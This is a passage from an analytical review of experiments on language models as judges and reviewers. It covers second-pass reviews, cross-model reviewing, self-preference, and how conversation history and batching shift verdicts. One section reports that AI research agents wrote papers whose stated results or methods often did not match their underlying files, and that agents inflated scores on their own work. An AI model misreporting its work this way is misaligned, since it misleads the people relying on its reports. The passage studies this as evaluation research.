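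The two advantages that faded had come from the first run, and results vary widely between runs. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a follow-up that reuses earlier reviews by the same model, reports that three runs of Cross-Context Review with the same model and method found 56, 37 and 29 of the planted errors, or between 19% and 37%. The follow-up also treats all the reused records as unverified because nobody can compare them with the model's raw output, so the doubt extends beyond the one run that the correction dropped.

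The remaining comparison is also flawed because it changes both the session and the number of reviews. One review in a new session beats two in the old one, but one review in the old session does nearly as well as one in a new session. The simplest explanation is that repeating the review made the results worse. The corrected version still concludes that a second review helps only in a new session, which seems stronger than its averages support.

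The condition with the original prompt scored below both the full conversation and the text alone. This result also doesn't fit the idea that a judge gets worse the more it knows about how a text came about, since the condition should then have scored between the other two. The low score may just be noise, though.

Language also complicates the comparison, because the same-session reviews were in Korean and the new-session reviews were in English. Nothing in a new session prompted the model to continue in Korean. The model may reason better in English, but the list of planted errors was in Korean, so the program may have had more trouble matching English findings to it.

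How an experimenter recreates the "same session" also matters. A separate call can reproduce it exactly by resending the whole conversation. But if the call contains only a pasted transcript, the text arrives as a user's message and the effects of message roles may disappear. If the experimenter plants an error, it isn't really the model's own, and the earlier conversation presumably contains no reasoning that defends it. This could make a same-session reviewer look more impartial than it would be about its own mistakes.

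### Looking twice in new sessions

If repetition is the problem, it should cause trouble in new sessions too. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), from the same research program, tested this with the same model and again with 30 texts and 150 planted errors:

| Second round | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 37.6% |
| Reviewer reads its earlier questions and the author's answers | 30.3% |
| Reviewer reads its earlier questions only | 29.3% |
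| Another review in a new session, with the text alone | 26.3% |

(The single review gets 37.6% here, against 28.6% in the corrected first experiment. The program that matches findings to errors had changed, and the absolute figures depend on how strict it is. This nine-point difference is larger than any gap between the four original conditions.)

Every kind of second round lowered F1. When the second round used questions and answers, recall rose by about 8 points, but the average number of false findings per text rose from 5.2 to 8.5. *More Rounds, More Noise* attributes the extra false findings to pressure to report something after the real errors have run out, but the precision and F1 of the first review imply that it had found only about half of them. The model seems to have trouble telling its correct findings from its false ones, however many errors are left.

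The last row of the table has a simpler explanation. That condition pools the findings of both reviews, so it lists about twice as many problems as a single review. If two reviews list mostly the same real errors but different false ones, pooling them lowers precision even if the second review is as good as the first. The condition also had only one run.

Still, the result undermines the idea that a second review helps if it takes place in a new session. Adding a second review cut F1 by 30% in new sessions here and by 20% in the original session in the first experiment. The two figures come from different matching programs, so it means little that the drop was larger in new sessions, but neither experiment shows a benefit from repeating the review.

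Combining reviews by majority vote worked slightly better. When a finding counted only if it appeared in at least two of three independent reviews, F1 was 39.3%. That is 1.7 points higher than with a single review, but it requires three times as many reviews.

The researcher also had new sessions review the draft of the first paper. One of them found 15 errors. A later session, told to focus on the references, found that 7 of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. Its narrower task probably contributed more to this finding than its empty history did.

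In a revision loop, the same model may make opposite mistakes depending on whether it is asked to find errors or give a score. A reviewer that must list problems tends to list too many, while the GPT-3.5 judge in the essay experiment sometimes gave only praise and high scores.

### Second passes by people and by models

None of this shows whether a second look is a bad idea in general or only for language models. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models directly. Both groups got the same instructions. They answered a question, then saw it again with an earlier answer, which they could keep or change.

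The annotator did three tasks. In the first, the annotator read a film review and guessed the reviewer's rating from 1 to 10. In the second, based on a collection called MalAlgoQA, the annotator saw an answer to a mathematics question and picked which of four lines of reasoning led to it. In the third, TISER, the annotator answered questions about the order of events in a text. The score for the film task is the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared difference between the guess and the true rating, so a guess two points off counts as 4 and lower scores are better. The score for the other two tasks is the percentage of correct answers.

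| Annotator | Film ratings (error) | MalAlgoQA (% correct) | TISER (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 |
| People (average) | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 |

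People improved on all three tasks, while the models got worse at film ratings and hardly changed on the other two. The film ratings slightly overstate how well people revise, because people started with more errors than any model and ended only about level with the models' second attempts. MalAlgoQA is a fairer comparison because people and Claude began with almost the same accuracy. People gained 5 points there, while Claude lost 1.4.

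Tao and colleagues also had each model answer again ten times without seeing its first answer. This matters because a second answer can differ from the first through random sampling alone. On film ratings, all five models did significantly worse when they could see the earlier answer. On MalAlgoQA, seeing the earlier answer made no significant difference for four models, while Claude did slightly worse. The paper reports no significant gain anywhere, but its table contains one for Claude on TISER, where accuracy was 54.8% with the earlier answer and 53.0% without it.

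The models in this experiment already had most of what a new session offers. They saw the task and the earlier answer without any prior conversation, and the prompt described that answer as another annotator's even when the model had written it. So neither the blind spot for a model's own messages nor being told the answer was its own can explain the poor second passes. Removing the conversation isn't enough to produce good ones.

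The prompt's wording explains some of the result. It asked the annotator to agree or disagree, which may encourage needless changes. When the prompt instead asked for a change only if the model could identify a specific error, the models revised their film ratings much less often, and the harm shrank but didn't go away. The film results also don't show whether the second ratings were inflated, because squared error penalizes ratings that are too high and too low equally.

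Tao and colleagues argue that a model can't reduce its uncertainty by rereading its own answer without outside information. This describes these models fairly well, but it can't be right as a general principle, since the people had no outside information either and still improved. Most of the models are from 2024, but two newer ones showed the same pattern on MalAlgoQA, where GPT-5-mini went from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

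The models' weakness depended on the task. On MalAlgoQA they changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as correct ones, so they could partly identify their mistakes. On film ratings the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. Scoring an essay is much more like rating a film, so this result is discouraging for self-review of prose.

Even when Tao and colleagues told the models which MalAlgoQA answers were wrong, Mistral and Llama corrected only about 17% of them. A model that ruled out its first answer and guessed among the other three would correct 33%. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41%. The feedback still helped every model overall, partly because it stopped them from changing correct answers.

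Keeping the history can be worthwhile when the judge is external and reliable. In *A-ProS* (2026), a system built on GPT-5 and a DeepSeek model attempted programming problems and received verdicts on its submissions. After three rounds of feedback, it had solved 40.4% of the problems with the full conversation in its prompt, and 29.8% when the researchers cleared the conversation before each new attempt. Here the history helps the author of the code repeat fewer mistakes, and it can't bias the judge. A developer could reasonably keep the history for the author and withhold it from the judge, as the standard self-refinement loop does.

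### A reviewer from another company

Another remedy is to use a different model as the judge. Tao and colleagues found that models could improve each other's answers on MalAlgoQA mainly when the reviser was stronger than the model that wrote the answer, so the benefit came from the reviser's greater ability rather than from using a different model.

For scores, the best evidence is a grid of reviewers and authors in Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*. Three agents, which are models that can run programs and edit files, each produced 39 computer science papers. They were OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4), Anthropic's Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code (K2.5). Each agent then reviewed all 117 papers, with access to the code and results behind them, and gave each paper a score from 0 to 10. The average scores were:

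| Author of the papers | Score from Codex | Score from Claude Code | Score from Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.9 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Code | 2.9 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| Kimi Code | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| All three | 2.9 | 3.9 | 5.7 |

The differences between reviewers (the rows) are far larger than any sign of favouritism. Kimi Code scored the same papers 2.8 points higher on average than Codex did, and it scored its own papers lowest. If a developer replaced Codex with Kimi Code as the reviewer of Codex's papers, hoping for a more impartial judge, their average score would rise from 3.9 to 5.7.

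Zhang and colleagues correctly conclude that general severity matters more than self-favour, but their table also shows some self-favour. The cells in which an agent reviews its own papers average 4.5, and the others average about 4.0. Differences in reviewers' severity and papers' general quality cancel out in this comparison, as in Alexander's study, which leaves about half a point of self-favour.

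Most of the self-preference inflation comes from Codex, which scored its own papers one point above Claude Code's. Kimi Code, which had no papers of its own in that comparison, scored Claude Code's half a point above Codex's. Claude Code scored its own papers 0.6 points above Codex's, almost the same margin as Kimi Code's.

Codex may have had a good reason to favour its own papers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the papers by hand and found results or methods that didn't match the underlying files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. The reviewing instructions made such mismatches grounds for rejection, so a reviewer that applied this rule more strictly than the others would favour Codex's papers whoever had written them. In that case, the preference would come from a standard, perhaps a sensible one, that Codex applied both as author and as judge.

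The human inspectors checked integrity but gave no overall scores, so the table can't show which reviewer was closest to human opinion. Kimi Code was probably too generous, at least in its highest scores. It gave at least one paper an 8, the threshold for acceptance, while Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers would get into a leading venue.

The agents also reviewed their own work as they worked and revised it when their score was below a threshold. Kimi Code's scores for its research ideas rose in every round of revision, by 3 points on average, but all three reviewers gave its finished papers the lowest scores. Some of the rise in its own scores was to be expected anyway, as with the rejected papers in *LLM-REVal*, because the agents revised only work they had scored low.

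Adding a second model as a reviewer may help more than replacing the original model with it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, one review by each model found a combined 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. The second model wasn't significantly better on its own. It did better on documents and the original model did better on code, so each could catch some errors the other missed.

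The 56.7% figure counts only errors found and ignores false alarms, which are why repeated reviews looked bad. It also comes from one of the more favourable pairings of runs, chosen after the fact. The second model always reviewed in a new session, so the experiment can't show whether a different model would stay as independent after reading the original conversation.

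## Whether a longer history changes the judge's verdicts

In the essay experiment, GPT-3.5's scores exceeded the human scores by more when both roles could read three past iterations than when they could read one. It would be natural to conclude that inflation grows with the length of the history. But "a longer history" can mean several things:

- *More past drafts of the same text.* The judge has already criticised and scored earlier versions of the essay it is grading.
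- *More past verdicts on other texts.* The judge works through unrelated items in one conversation, much as a teacher marks a stack of exams.
- *A longer conversation to judge.* The judge has no history of its own, but the text it grades is a dialogue, and the dialogue gets longer.

Most of the recent data come from sets of unrelated items and from long dialogues. In both cases, the judge had neither read earlier drafts nor advised the author.

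### Up to fifty earlier verdicts

The largest test of how past verdicts affect a judge is *AMEL* ("accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"), which Sid-Ali Temkit released in 2026 from the GitHub account chutapp. Temkit tested 12 models, from the small GPT-4.1 Nano to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on yes-or-no questions about 63 items. The models had to decide whether a piece of code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was healthy.

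Each model judged each item alone, and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and verdicts about other items. The earlier verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. They were all correct, with "no" for bad code and "yes" for good code. With ten repetitions of each combination, the experiment took 84,088 calls.

For a history with a prevailing answer, the measure is:

bias score = share of the prevailing answer with the history − share of that answer without it

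If a judge answers "no" on an item 4 times out of 10 when the item appears alone, and 6 times out of 10 after a mostly negative history, its bias score is +0.2.

The average score was −0.054, or about five percentage points. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the scores gives an effect size of d = −0.17, which is small by the usual conventions. The effect on verdicts looks larger, since a history changed the model's most common answer in 15.3% of cases overall and 29.3% of cases about code. Chance accounts for some of these changes, because the models didn't always give the same answer even without a history.

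Adding a history had the largest effect on items the model answered inconsistently without one. When its ten no-history answers to an item were split about 7 to 3 or more evenly, d was −0.36, compared with −0.15 when all ten were the same. Random variation is also larger for items with split answers, but that alone shouldn't push their average in one direction.

The size of the overall effect is less certain than you would expect from the number of calls. About 7% of the responses contained no clear yes or no, and Temkit calculated that if all of them had gone one way, the effect size (d) could be anywhere from about −0.32 to −0.03. Neither extreme is realistic, but the range is much wider than the ordinary 95% interval of −0.21 to −0.13. An earlier release gave d as −0.14 because the program that read the answers had counted too many hedged replies as "no". Correcting this changed d to −0.17.

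### Toward the history or away from it

Temkit concludes that models move toward the conversation's prevailing answer. However, the bias score is defined so that a negative score means they move away from it.

In Temkit's examples, a negative bias score means more "yes" answers. One comment called a proposal the dumbest idea ever. Without a history, GPT-4.1 Nano judged the comment inappropriate 10 times out of 10. After ten mostly negative turns, it judged the same comment appropriate 10 times out of 10, and the bias score for this item is −1. The confusion seems to come from reading the score as a change in the share of "yes" answers, in which case −0.113 after mostly negative histories would mean that the models said "no" more often.

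The size of some scores also rules out the other reading. On the code questions, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B gave "yes" an average probability of only 0.13 and 0.14 without a history. In one test with these two models and mostly negative verdicts, the bias score was −0.39. This could be a 39-point fall in the share of "no" answers, but not in the share of "yes" answers, which started at about 13%.

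Under the stated definition, the results look like this:

| Earlier verdicts | Average bias score | Change in the judge's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | "yes" about 11 points more often |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | "yes" about 5 points more often |
| Half and half | −0.101 | unclear, because neither answer prevails |

Both lopsided histories seem to make the judges more lenient, especially the negative one. The probabilities for the code questions are consistent with this, since "yes" became more likely for both models after mostly positive and mostly negative histories. The headline figure of five points is hard to interpret because it averages the three rows, and the first two have opposite signs even though the answers moved in the same direction.

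Even when the direction of the shift is ignored, negative histories shifted verdicts 1.52 times as much as positive ones did.

One possible explanation is that the correct earlier verdicts worked as examples. A judge that rejects almost all code shown on its own may be less harsh on the next piece after a few clear failures. Verdicts on clearly bad items hardly changed, which fits this explanation. But the "right" answer for ambiguous items was "yes" only because Temkit had coded it that way, so more "yes" answers don't necessarily mean better judgement. The raw answers are public, and recounting the "yes" answers under each type of history would show which way the verdicts shifted.

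### Five turns and fifty

Histories of 5 and 50 turns had practically the same effect. The fitted line changes by less than 0.2 percentage points between them. Only the evenly split histories showed statistically significant growth, and it was tiny.

This pattern may not hold for every model. When Temkit examined the probability of "yes" instead of the final answers, it barely changed between 5 and 50 turns for GPT-4.1 Nano, but for Llama it rose by 4 points with mostly negative histories and by 13 points with mostly positive ones. The experiment has no histories of one to four turns, so it can't show how quickly the effect appears.

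Temkit also placed five negative verdicts at the start, at the end, or throughout a conversation of 50 turns, with a balanced mix in the other 45. The bias scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, which Temkit takes as evidence that five negative turns are enough to bias the judge wherever they appear. But on the same code questions, a balanced history of 50 turns gave scores of −0.30 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.45 for Llama, an average of about −0.38, so the 45 balanced turns may have produced the whole effect.

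The content of the turns matters more than their number. When Temkit filled the history with 50 factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, GPT-4.1 Nano's score was −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Llama's was −0.18, less than half its score with balanced verdicts. Most of the shift therefore seems to come from earlier judgments in the same conversation.

### Batches in one prompt

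Developers often put many items into one prompt to save money, which gives the judge a history of its own verdicts within a single reply. These batches are a useful check on Temkit's artificial histories.

In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), three judges accepted or rejected 30 research proposals in one shared context, using 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance. The results for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were similar. This is a *contrast effect*, in which a judge rates a text more favorably after a bad one.

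Part of that 6.4-point gap would occur without any bias, because a proposal can't follow itself. A judge that always accepts the same 21 of 30 proposals would still show a gap of 3.4 points. After an acceptance, it would accept 20 of the other 29 proposals (69.0%), and after a rejection, 21 of 29 (72.4%). The 95% interval for Gemini's gap runs from 3.9 to 8.9 points, so a real contrast effect probably remains, but it may be only half as large as the measured gap.

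Even so, this supports interpreting Temkit's results as the judge moving away from the history's overall leaning. The mostly negative histories raised the share of "yes" answers by about 6 points more than the mostly positive ones did.

Temkit also tested natural batches, with three models judging all 21 items on a topic in one conversation. With the good items first and the bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%, but an unbiased judge would also reject more items toward the end. When good and bad items alternated, the verdicts did not drift significantly.

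In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) compared batched verdicts with verdicts on single items. The majority verdict from fifteen random batches still differed from the single-item verdict in 8.4% to 17.8% of decisions. They explain that a small change in score can change the verdict when a text is close to the pass mark. If the pass mark is 4.0, a drop of 0.1 points fails a text that scores 4.05 but doesn't affect the verdict on one that scores 3.2. By editing a single reply, they also found that both the judge's earlier verdicts and the neighbouring texts affect the result.

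Shuffling the batch and taking a majority vote over nine orders removed only some of the changed verdicts; 52% to 60% remained. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time and storing the shared part of the prompt to reduce the cost.

Batching can also make a judge more lenient overall. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-3B approved more items, both correctly and wrongly, when it judged them in batches. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

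### Earlier verdicts on the same text

A low score for a neighbouring text can raise the score of the text now being judged, but a low score for that text's own previous version seems to lower it. In the anchoring experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, a low earlier score made most judges mark an unchanged answer down.

With 4 out of 5 as the pass mark, the share of answers that passed fell substantially for some judges, by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 for GPT-4.1. In another test, GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them when it saw only the message and 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label.

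These prompts also contained an attempt number from 1 to 4, the closest any of these experiments comes to varying the apparent number of drafts a judge has seen. But the number always appeared with the earlier score, so the effect of a fourth attempt rather than a second is unknown. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore both the number and the score didn't reduce the drop when it scored a summary.

### Long runs of revision

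Long self-refinement runs seem the obvious place to study many past drafts. The longest is in *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025), where GPT-4.1 had to write four coherent paragraphs, each ending with a given sentence. The researchers ran 50 rounds, then added another 50. Scores under self-refinement levelled off and then declined, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the growing context.

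The scores fell because the author's writing got worse, or at least less coherent by the standard used. GPT-4.1 also did the scoring, but it rated each piece from 1 to 10 against the same reference text, so the scores wouldn't show whether a judge with the full history had become more lenient over those rounds.

Length alone probably didn't cause the decline either. Song and colleagues also tested a method in which the author model reads its earlier attempts with a numerical score for each, but no written feedback. Its context also grew, but its results kept improving through the extra rounds, and limiting it to the last three attempts made them worse. For self-refinement with Qwen3-32B, raising the context limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens increased the share of competition problems solved from 33% to 43%, but lowered the win rate in creative writing from 46.3% to 44.4%.

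Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) found something similar in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, which studied 12-turn conversations using checks such as running the code. After the first few turns, vague requests to improve the work often stopped helping or made correct answers wrong, while specific requests still changed what they were meant to change. This finding is also about the model writing the work, so it may explain why a human score stalls in a long loop but not why a judge's score keeps rising.

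In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), models drafted patents for nine inventions and revised them four times, and the judge's score kept rising. In the faster of two settings, it rose from 5.43 to 6.71 when the drafting model received the judge's report, and to 6.33 when it revised without one. The paper warns that the drafts may not have improved as much by a patent attorney's standards. Part of the difference between the two final scores may come from telling the drafting model what the judge scores highly. The drafts changed in every round, so the rise doesn't show that the judge became more generous.

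### When the conversation is the text

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the text being judged and gave the judge no conversation history. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, played the doctor in 200 medical training scenarios, and Mistral Small played the patient. Each consultation had eight turns, four by each side. The researchers also made shorter versions containing only the first two, four or six turns.

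The same eight models served as judges. A judge read all eight consultations for a scenario in one prompt, in random order and without names. It scored each doctor on five criteria, then ranked them from first to eighth. The main measure is:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the author's own judge

If the other judges rank a consultation fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is +1. Every judge ranks the same consultation, so writing well does not by itself increase a model's measured bias.

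| Visible turns | Answer Rank Bias | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.57 | +0.49 to +0.65 |
| 4 | +0.53 | +0.45 to +0.60 |
| 6 | +0.62 | +0.54 to +0.70 |
| 8 | +0.61 | +0.53 to +0.69 |

The judges favoured their own consultations by a little over half a place at every length. The differences between lengths were not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

Individual judges varied around that average. GPT-5.6 Sol's bias rose from +0.77 at two turns to +1.20 at eight, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from +1.05 to +0.65. These changes may be real and cancel out in the average, or they may be noise, because each model produced one consultation per scenario and each judge ranked it once at each length.

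Ansari and colleagues also report the *Own-Answer Win Rate*, the share of rival consultations that a judge ranks below its own. It fell from 72.6% to 29.9% for Qwen 3.5 122B and rose from 51.6% to 88.4% for Claude Opus 5 as conversations lengthened from two to eight turns. Taken alone, these figures could suggest that longer conversations eliminate Qwen's self-preference and make Claude's much worse.

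The other judges' rankings show what happened. With seven rivals, a judge's average rank for its own consultation is 8 − 7 × its win rate. Adding the Answer Rank Bias gives approximately the average rank from the other judges:

| Model | Visible turns | Win rate | Rank from its own judge | Rank from the others | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 2 | 72.6% | 2.9 | 3.5 | +0.62 |
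| Qwen 3.5 122B | 8 | 29.9% | 5.9 | 6.3 | +0.41 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 51.6% | 4.4 | 4.5 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 | 88.4% | 1.8 | 2.3 | +0.47 |

At eight turns, the other judges also ranked Qwen almost three places lower and Claude more than two places higher. Most of the change in win rates therefore comes from how good all the judges found the consultations. Even when Qwen ranked close to last, it still rated itself higher than the other judges did.

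Answer Rank Bias also has a weakness, because a text that everyone ranks near the top can't rise much further. In a separate test with 620 single medical questions, Claude Opus 5 ranked its answer above 99.4% of its rivals. Its bias was +0.97, almost the maximum possible when the other judges ranked its answers second on average. The increase in bias from two to eight turns is more notable because the maximum possible bias was shrinking.

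The number of words had a clearer effect than the number of turns. Among consultations with the same number of turns, one with twice as many words ranked 1.7 to 3 places higher. Models also favoured their own consultations somewhat more when these were longer than usual. The opposite was true for the single questions, so longer texts do not always attract more self-preference.

These results don't measure inflation relative to human opinion, because the physicians' review of the rankings was still incomplete. Rankings also can't show whether judges become more generous as consultations get longer, because being equally lenient toward everything ranked doesn't change the order.

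### One past draft against three

These results are consistent with the essay experiment, where the longest history was three iterations. The shortest in *AMEL* was five verdicts, so an effect that grows between one and three iterations and levels off by five verdicts would fit both. The comparison is loose, because an iteration contains a whole draft with feedback and a verdict can be a single word.

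The essay judge had also helped to shape the text it scored, unlike the judges in the other two experiments. In Temkit's test, nobody had revised the item in response to the judge's advice, so the judge couldn't give credit for following that advice or drift toward its own reading of the rubric. The medical judges hadn't given any advice either. If helping to shape the text raised the essay judge's scores, neither experiment would detect it.

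These experiments also don't support the essay result, which remains uncertain for the reasons given earlier. The test suggested there was to have one model score the same essay with different amounts of history. It would be more informative if some prompts contained equally long histories from the revision of another essay. If the score rose with both kinds of history, the likely cause would be length or the habit of advising, but if it rose only with the essay's own history, the cause would be the content of those drafts and comments.
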